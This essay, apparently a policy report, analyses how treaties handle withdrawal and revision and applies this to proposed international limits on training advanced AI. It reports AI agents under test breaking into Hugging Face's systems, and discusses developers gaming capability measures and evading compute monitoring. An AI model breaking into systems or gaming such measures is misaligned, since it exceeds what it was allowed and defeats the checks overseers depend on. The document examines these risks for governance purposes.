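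The opposing argument is that governments will leave whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient. Helfer notes that others may put less effort into complying because they can't rely on the treaty to last. One departure can also encourage more. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed within two months. All five had become more worried about Russia, so the timing doesn't show that one departure caused another, but the six-month notice period made it easy for them to leave at about the same time. The treaty doesn't let a country complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced a suspension instead, although the treaty doesn't provide for one.

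States rarely withdraw from multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5 percent, had lost a party. Some of those withdrawals happened because the parties were replacing an old treaty with a new one. But the count gives an obsolete labour convention the same weight as a major arms treaty, and it leaves out two-party treaties, which end when either side withdraws.

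Schmidt argues that withdrawing from a treaty damages a country's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. This prospect will deter a government only if it values those future agreements. Japan in 1934 and North Korea in 2003 were already moving away from cooperation with most of the other parties.

Easy exit was not the main cause of any of the four withdrawals. Japan had to give two years' notice and wait until the treaty's fourteenth year, yet it left at the first opportunity. Exit terms seem to have more effect on how much warning the other parties get than on whether a determined government leaves.

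### Treaties that survive on paper

A party can also stop observing a treaty without leaving it. Russia remained a party to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe for almost sixteen years after it suspended its participation in 2007. If the American accusations were correct, it also tested and deployed banned missiles while still a party to the INF Treaty. Conversely, governments can respect limits that have no legal force.

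| | Limits still restrained both sides | Limits no longer restrained at least one side |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | New START before 2023 | INF Treaty in its last years |
| Treaty not in force | SALT II, 1979 to 1986 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 2002 |

SALT II, an American–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles and bombers, never entered into force, but both governments largely kept to its limits. In 1985 the United States decided to retire an older missile submarine to stay within the limit after adding a new one. The following year, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations, it deliberately exceeded the limit, and it did not have to give notice.

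What countries build after a limit ends is some evidence of whether it was restraining them. Britain began building new battleships on the first day of 1937, as soon as the naval limits ended, which suggests that the limits had restrained it until then. New START's effect is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States and Russia had both planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. If their arsenals stay the same size for a few years, the reason could be mutual restraint or simply the time it takes to change those plans. Without inspections, each government must rely on its own satellites and intelligence to judge whether the other is still within the old limits.

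## How proposed AI agreements provide for their own revision

No AI treaty is in force yet, but researchers have drafted several that would limit the most advanced systems. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call many of their numbers guesses, so the procedures for changing them matter a lot.

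### What the parties would adjust

Most proposals regulate training, in which a developer runs calculations to build a model from data. They set a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times that number.

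Proposed AI agreements set thresholds on training computation as a substitute for limits on what a model can do, which nobody can confidently predict before training it. Developers can estimate the computation in advance, and large amounts of it require expensive chips that inspectors can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends using a threshold as a first filter to pick out the models that need closer examination.

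An agreement would also have to limit how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues set this limit at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so how long they would take to exceed a training limit depends on where the parties set it.

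| Training limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| 10²² FLOP | 7 days |

If the parties cut the training limit to a tenth, an unmonitored cluster could exceed it in about ten weeks. They would probably have to reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters at the same time, perhaps to eight chips, a figure that Scher and colleagues mention.

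Small clusters are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate comes from a single study using open sources, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the parties could lower a limit in a day without gaining any new ability to enforce it.

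Tests of what finished models can do would also need regular revision, because the science behind them is immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. They also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. But one that passes may still be harmless, since a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an earlier AI treaty, want developers to prove that their models are safe. Uncertain results would leave a limit unchanged under Righetti's approach, but would count against the developer under Miotti and Wasil's.

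Finally, the parties would have to decide what research to restrict. Models could still improve through better methods if only computation were limited, so Scher and colleagues propose also restricting work on more efficient training, on training across scattered chips, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips.

### How far the proposed thresholds differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four recent proposals: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Scholefield and colleagues cover earlier ones by Miotti and Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. (A dash means that neither review lists a threshold of that kind.)

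| Proposal | Oversight above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The highest compute threshold proposed for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. A developer with 16,000 H100s would reach the lowest in under a day and the highest in two years. The thresholds for oversight differ by a factor of ten thousand, and Miotti helped write both the proposal with the lowest and the one with the highest.

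The gap is partly due to different aims. Scher and colleagues set their ban below the largest models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms, while a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed models larger than almost any that existed then. But the gap also exists because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, so negotiators would probably want to change whatever number they chose.

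The parties would also have to decide how often to consider revisions. Miotti and Wasil proposed a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have studied compute thresholds in domestic regulation, suggested that revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

### The Scher draft, clause by clause

Article IV bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to hand over their code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Because either country's inspectors could refuse, the United States or China could tighten the rules in practice, anywhere in the world, without changing the thresholds.

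Article XIII provides for technical reviews, in which a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, could test any model trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still in the right place. For example, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could do what had previously taken 10²⁴, that would be evidence for lowering the threshold. The Montreal Protocol requires a similar assessment at least every four years, whereas these reviews would be at the technical body's discretion.

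Article III divides the power to act on this evidence between the technical body's Director-General, who would propose changes, and an Executive Council, which would consider them and initially have two members, the United States and China. Either country could veto any decision of the technical body. The wording leaves unclear whether an ordinary change would need the council's approval or would stand unless one country vetoed it. This matters a good deal because it determines what happens when a government does nothing.

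The rule for emergencies is clearer. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of a cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Suppose the Director-General lowered the threshold for banned training runs from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 1 March, while a company had permission for a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The company would have to stop the run, but could resume it at the end of the month if either the United States or China withheld approval.

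No mechanism in the environmental or shipping treaties works as quickly. But thirty days is a short time to persuade two rival governments, and the draft does not settle whether the Director-General could renew an emergency change that had lapsed.

Article VIII lets the technical body change the boundaries of restricted research, again subject to the veto. Every party would have a representative in the division that handles these changes. A very detailed list of restricted research could be counterproductive, because researchers could learn from it which ideas look most promising. Western governments had a similar worry when they kept Novichoks out of the chemical weapons negotiations. The draft depends less on its list than it otherwise would, because Article I also bans developing superintelligence "by any means".

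Under Article XIV, amendments to the main text would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them. The other parties would receive a copy and an explanation, and could suggest amendments of their own, but they would not vote on amendments or ratify them. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, which Scher and colleagues think may be too seldom. The council would not need the conference's approval for anything.

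So two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few states have to agree, and they expect other powerful countries might join the council. Countries outside the council would get something in return, since only parties to the treaty could own large clusters of AI chips. Still, this goes much further than the Montreal Protocol, where any vote on an adjustment needs the support of a majority of developing countries. Many parliaments would probably object, as President Reagan did to the seabed mining rules.

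Scher and colleagues value the veto because it prevents either of the two main powers from relaxing the limits alone under short-term pressure. But it makes tightening just as hard, and an unchanged limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. By contrast, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 made one of the planned cuts harder to cancel than to deepen. So far the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, but not on limits that such a council could revise.

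### Leaving the threshold to safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would instead give this job to AI safety institutes, the technical government agencies that test advanced models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could also add other measures.

Crossing the threshold would trigger audits instead of a ban. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The institutes could therefore respond to an alarming model without first agreeing on a new threshold for all states. But they would rely heavily on tests that are still immature, and that immaturity is what makes a compute threshold attractive.

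Rivalry between governments could still affect their institutes. Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada at the time of writing, but thought the treaty would also need China. They cite other researchers who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The main evidence for a stricter limit might then come from American officials testing American models, and China would have to trust their results.

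### When the parties should relax the limits

The parties might also want to loosen the limits. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for doing so: years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and think the halt could last for decades.

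Finke examines this question more closely, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute limit. Finke rates each possible condition on whether it tracks the real danger, whether the parties can tell that someone has met it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
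|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date is simple, but companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race as soon as it ended. A record without incidents may show only that existing, limited models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose. A global AI project might become so powerful that governments would refuse to create it.

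Progress in safety rates highest for accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If the parties to an agreement had made the first result the condition for raising a compute limit, they would have raised the limit too early.

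Finke recommends postponing the decision because nobody can yet write a good condition. The agreement would limit training for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This gives a reluctant government much more power than it would have under the Scher draft, which has no expiry date. Suppose one major power wants to resume unrestricted training and the other does not. The Scher draft would keep the limits in place until both agreed to lift them, but under Finke's plan the first government could end them by rejecting every proposed condition and extension. New START expired in much the same way. Finke does suggest that the limits could continue with the agreement of only some of the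 parties, which would help if the reluctant government were not one of those whose agreement was required.

The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the parties would want to be free to respond by the time the outsider's was ready. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

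The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences. It is also hard to see who would take chips away from the United States or China. They suggest, among other options, that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

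### How European law handles revision

The European Union already has a compute threshold in force. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then meet extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

Article 51 of the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This works like tacit acceptance, except that no single government can block the change or opt out. Parliament or the Council can also take this power back from the Commission at any time.

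The exact threshold matters less than it would under a ban, because a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below it. The Commission can therefore correct for a poorly placed threshold before changing it.

Two American attempts to delegate the same power failed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and let the commerce secretary revise the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar threshold, which a state agency could have revised. The EU's procedure is more secure because it rests on legislation, and on courts that can enforce it against member states. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such courts to enforce it.

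The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a far slower procedure. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, must approve an amendment, and every party must then accept it. The United States and Japan have signed the convention but have no seat on the committee, so if they joined, they would protect themselves from an unwanted amendment by refusing to accept it. If all 21 current signatories were parties, and each had a one in ten chance of accepting an amendment in any given year, it would probably take more than thirty years for all of them to accept it. A party could leave with only about three months' notice.

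This is less of a problem for the convention than it would be for a treaty with thresholds, because the convention contains general principles and leaves most details to each party. Its parties will also meet to exchange information and make recommendations on what the text means. But the convention is not yet in force, so none of this has started.

### OpenAI's moving limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own abilities grew, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

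A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The limits would depend at least partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

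(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed to keep to.

With a perplexity limit instead of a compute threshold, the parties would not have to keep tightening the limit as training becomes more efficient, because perplexity falls when a developer finds a better algorithm as well as when it uses more chips. Perplexity is also fairly predictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that prediction errors decline smoothly as computation increases, so developers can estimate a model's perplexity before training it.

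But perplexity measures only part of a model's capability. A limit on it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable.

Companies could also game the measure, though some ways of doing so are easy to prevent. Perplexity depends on how a model divides up its text. If two models predict the same page equally well overall, but one splits it into 200 pieces and the other into 250, the first might have a perplexity of 4 and the second about 3. Measuring per character instead of per piece removes the difference. A worse score would allow a company to continue, so it could deliberately make its model worse at the kind of text in the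 test, perhaps by leaving similar material out of the training data. This would be harder to prevent.

A treaty could use several measures together, so that a company would have to manipulate all of them. PauseAI's threshold already combines computation, model size and expected abilities. Each extra measure would make cheating harder but would also give the parties another number to negotiate and keep up to date.

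## Testing the mechanisms against the speed and rivalry of AI development

How often the parties would need to revise a compute limit depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year developers can reach a given level of ability with 1/g of the computation they needed the year before. After t years, a fixed cap of C permits what once needed

C × gᵗ.

If g is 3, the cap permits three times as much after one year, about 11 times as much after 2.2 years (the time the Kigali Amendment took from adoption to entry into force), and 243 times as much after five years (the length of a Paris Agreement cycle).

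### How fast a fixed limit weakens

The latest estimate of g, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier estimates. The main one tracks the computation needed to run a model, not to train it, so the result is only a rough guide to how fast a training cap would weaken.

Estimates for training alone vary more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, including gains from better data, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)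 estimated 60 by measuring how quickly developers match abilities that earlier models already had.

The last column of the table shows when a training run within the Scher draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Time for a cap to double in effect | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match today's 10²⁶ |
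|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 18 months | 9.8 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli | 9 months | 5.0 years |
| 3 | The example above | 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 2.0 years |
| 60 | MIRI | 2 months | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, so researchers have to fit trend lines to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one of its methods, if used carelessly, could show a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year.

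A treaty would also change g. Restrictions on research would lower it, and so might the cap itself, because some improvements help most in very large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale, but 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. Researchers have measured efficiency gains while training runs were growing, and some of those gains might not continue if the parties stopped that growth.

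However, g could rise if AI systems took over more of the research. Tadepalli modelled whether this could produce a self-sustaining acceleration without additional chips or researchers, and the conditions for it held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli cautions against treating this figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. A training cap alone would not prevent such an acceleration, because companies could still run existing models to do research.

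Small clusters become more useful at the same rate. If g is 3, the 16 H100 chips that the Scher draft would leave unmonitored could do after five years what 3,888 could do at the start. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that limits on computation would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### What each procedure's delay would cost

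The table shows how much a fixed cap would weaken while the parties waited for a tighter one to take effect. A figure of 3 means that the computation allowed under the cap can achieve what once took three times as much.

| Procedure | Delay | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, shortest objection period | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Montreal adjustment, proposal to legal force | 1 year | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
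| SOLAS tacit acceptance, adoption to legal force | 1.5 years | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| Novichok listing, proposal to legal force | 1.7 years | 5 | 6 | 46 |
| Kigali Amendment, adoption to legal force | 2.2 years | 8 | 11 | 158 |
| Paris pledge cycle | 5 years | 98 | 243 | 100,000 |
| Doha Amendment, adoption to legal force | 8 years | 1,500 | 6,600 | 100 million |

The parties can allow for a predictable delay by setting the first cap lower. If they expect a year between proposal and legal force, and think g could be as high as 10, they need a cap at one-tenth of the level that worries them. A five-year delay would require a cap 100,000 times below that level, which would ban much harmless work.

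These figures make the procedures look faster than they are, because most of them leave out the time governments spend arguing before they adopt a change. At g = 3, a cap would have weakened 2,187-fold during the seven years governments argued before adopting the Kigali Amendment.

### A cap that falls on a preset schedule

The parties could have that argument once, at the start, by agreeing that the cap will fall each year to a third of the previous year's level unless they vote otherwise. The Montreal Protocol's timetables for CFCs worked similarly. A parliament would see the future limits before approving them.

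A schedule also changes the effect of a veto. If stopping the scheduled cuts requires both the United States and China to agree, the cap keeps falling when they deadlock. Under the Scher draft, a deadlock leaves the cap unchanged, and an unchanged cap becomes less restrictive every year.

The difficulty is choosing the rate. This table shows what a cap would permit after three years, relative to a starting level of 1, if the parties planned for g = 3 and were wrong.

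| Actual g | Fixed cap | Cap that falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37 |

At the low end, developers would lose most of what the parties meant to leave them. At the high end, the schedule would still fall behind, though by much less than a fixed cap would.

The parties could instead tie the cap to a new measurement of g each year, but governments would then argue over the measurement. According to Epoch AI, published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 once their margins of error are included. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), mention another automatic rule, which ties the threshold to the largest existing model. This suits a regulator who wants to supervise only the largest projects. Under a ban, however, the threshold would stay where it was, because nobody could lawfully train a larger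 model.

Heim and Koessler also point out that efficiency sets only the upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. If society becomes better protected against misuse, for instance, the same model may do less harm. The parties would therefore need some way to slow the schedule.

Unless the schedule had a floor, the parties would also have to keep lowering the size below which clusters go unmonitored. After ten years at this rate, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would be so low that 16 H100s could exceed it in 18 minutes.

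### Emergency tightening

The Scher draft's thirty-day emergency power is fast enough for any plausible g, since a cap weakens by only about 9 percent in thirty days at g = 3. But governments may not know by then what went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment about two months later, on 21 September, according to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). An emergency limit imposed on the day of the breach would have lapsed weeks before the assessment appeared, unless the United States and China had already agreed to keep it. A four-month limit would allow time for an assessment, but it would cost a company much more if the alarm proved false.

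A lower training cap would not have stopped those agents anyway, because OpenAI had already trained them. Barnett explains why acting after training is much harder. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The files for the best openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The ozone layer could begin to recover once countries stopped making CFCs, but tightening a training limit does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

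Emergency powers therefore have to work before a training run ends. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have each government develop and test plans for halting a run at short notice and for cutting off public access to a dangerous model. Without such preparation, governments might be unable to do either quickly, even if the rules changed overnight.

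### How AI differs from earlier treaty subjects

No country became weaker than its rivals by giving up CFCs, but advanced AI could bring military and economic power. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate change. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The same cap on both countries would let China catch up, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

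Rivals have limited valuable weapons before, when they feared the alternative more than the limits. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and argues that this kind of fear led states to accept nuclear inspections they would otherwise have refused. This precedent applies to AI only if American and Chinese leaders come to fear it in the same way. A better voting rule can't create that fear, but it can keep an agreement from weakening once leaders are afraid enough to make one.

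AI also has no obvious harmless substitute. A refrigerator can cool just as well with a different gas, but no safe product does everything a more capable general model would do. The proposed limits would preserve some of the benefits, since people could keep using existing models. The Scher draft would also let its technical body approve larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

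The Montreal Protocol's exemptions are a useful precedent for an AI treaty. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* credits their time limits and their review by an impartial technical body with keeping up the pressure for further cuts. But a CFC exempted for asthma inhalers is used only in inhalers, while a large model trained for medicine might be good at other things too. Reviewers would have to test what an exempted model could do as well as ask what it was for.

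Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Ozone scientists also lacked proof in 1987, but they could measure the hole over Antarctica. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

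The parties could still agree on narrower facts, such as how much computation a particular ability now requires. A treaty like the Scher draft would make these facts easier to establish, because developers would have to report information that researchers estimating g now lack.

Two states could block any important vote, and outvoting them would achieve little. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty that requires safeguards built into AI chips. It acknowledges that nothing would physically stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without them, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating the thresholds. A preset schedule reduces the harm from a veto, but either state could still leave the treaty.

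Secret violations of an AI treaty would be harder to find than violations of the ozone treaty, and they could do more damage. Secretly making a small amount of CFCs does little harm, but a single hidden training run could produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical tools for monitoring AI chips and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If a fixed cap weakens threefold each year (g = 3), it would weaken by a factor of 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years.

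Existing tools can do part of the monitoring. In tests with cooperative data centres, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Military sites are a bigger problem. A government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it has nothing to hide, and the rival can't tell whether it does. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment should meet the standard used in nuclear inspections, which is to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. This would be enough if the other parties had time to respond before a hidden training run finished.

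### Who could supply trusted assessments

Any of these designs would need a source of evidence that rival governments accept. Two international efforts already publish assessments of AI. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and it has 40 experts from all regions.

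Neither answers specific questions that the parties need settled before a decision, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does. The safety report's range for g, 2 to 6, is a fair summary of the research, but over two years it implies that a cap would weaken by a factor of 4 to 36. The UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, covered seven broad fields, including economics, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, yearly assessments would be two or three doublings apart.

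The UN panel recognised that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is an argument for tightening by default and using the evidence to decide when to stop.

The panel's wide membership should make its findings easier for developing countries to accept. But *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Salvaggio (2026) has already criticized the panel, arguing in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that its attempt at neutrality produced a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it.

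A treaty would probably need its own technical panel, with access to what developers report in confidence. Finke argues that if the panel had to estimate the chance of catastrophe, governments that weighed the risks differently could reject its answer and resent its power. Finke instead suggests giving the panel a list of specific problems, agreed in advance, and having it judge whether each has been solved.

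### Whether loosening should need more votes than tightening

A panel could also be wrong and lead the parties to tighten a limit for no good reason. Patients might then wait longer for a treatment that a larger model would have helped find, and a government that thought the limit absurd might leave the treaty.

The case for making limits harder to loosen is that this mistake is usually easier to correct than the opposite one. Suppose an unnecessary year of restriction costs 1, while lifting a limit that was needed costs L. If p is the chance that the limit is needed, lifting it makes sense only when pL is less than 1 − p, which means that

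p < 1 / (1 + L).

If L is 100, the parties should be about 99 percent sure that the limit is unnecessary before they lift it. If L is 4, they need to be only 80 percent sure. Governments that disagree about L will therefore disagree about the voting rule, even if they accept the same evidence about p.

An unequal rule can also be abused. If either the United States or China could tighten the cap alone, whichever was behind could do so to hold back the other. A limit that is hard to undo may still fail to bind the countries it was aimed at, as happened with the whaling ban.

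A council with only two members can't set one majority for tightening and a larger one for loosening. It can require either one vote or both. A preset schedule avoids this problem because both governments agree to the tightening when they join, and both must agree again to stop it.

The rule would also have to define loosening. Even a one-year pause in the schedule should count, because at g = 3 it would let developers train models that needed three times as much computation a year earlier. Pausing should therefore be nearly as hard as raising the cap.

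### What the Montreal and Paris models offer

Advocates of a Montreal-style agreement can point out that its procedure could work for AI, since a year's delay is manageable if the parties leave a margin. In an exchange on Tom Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum page, one side calls ozone an exceptionally easy problem, and the other replies that AI development is also concentrated in a handful of companies. But this concentration does not provide a harmless substitute for AI. Aaron Scher names the Montreal Protocol as a precedent in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, but warns listeners not to assume that an AI treaty would be routine.

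The case for a Paris-style agreement is that governments might join it, although Harvard International Review concedes that they might also promise too little. Yearly pledges would fix the five-year delay between pledges, but not the more basic problem that AI risks may not add up the way emissions do. The planet warms less even if only half the world cuts its emissions, but a single country that doesn't limit its AI training could still build a dangerous model when every other country does.

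Pledges suit tasks where each government's effort helps regardless of what others do, such as reporting incidents, testing models before release, and protecting hospitals and power grids from attack. A country that protects its power grid is safer even if no other country does the same.
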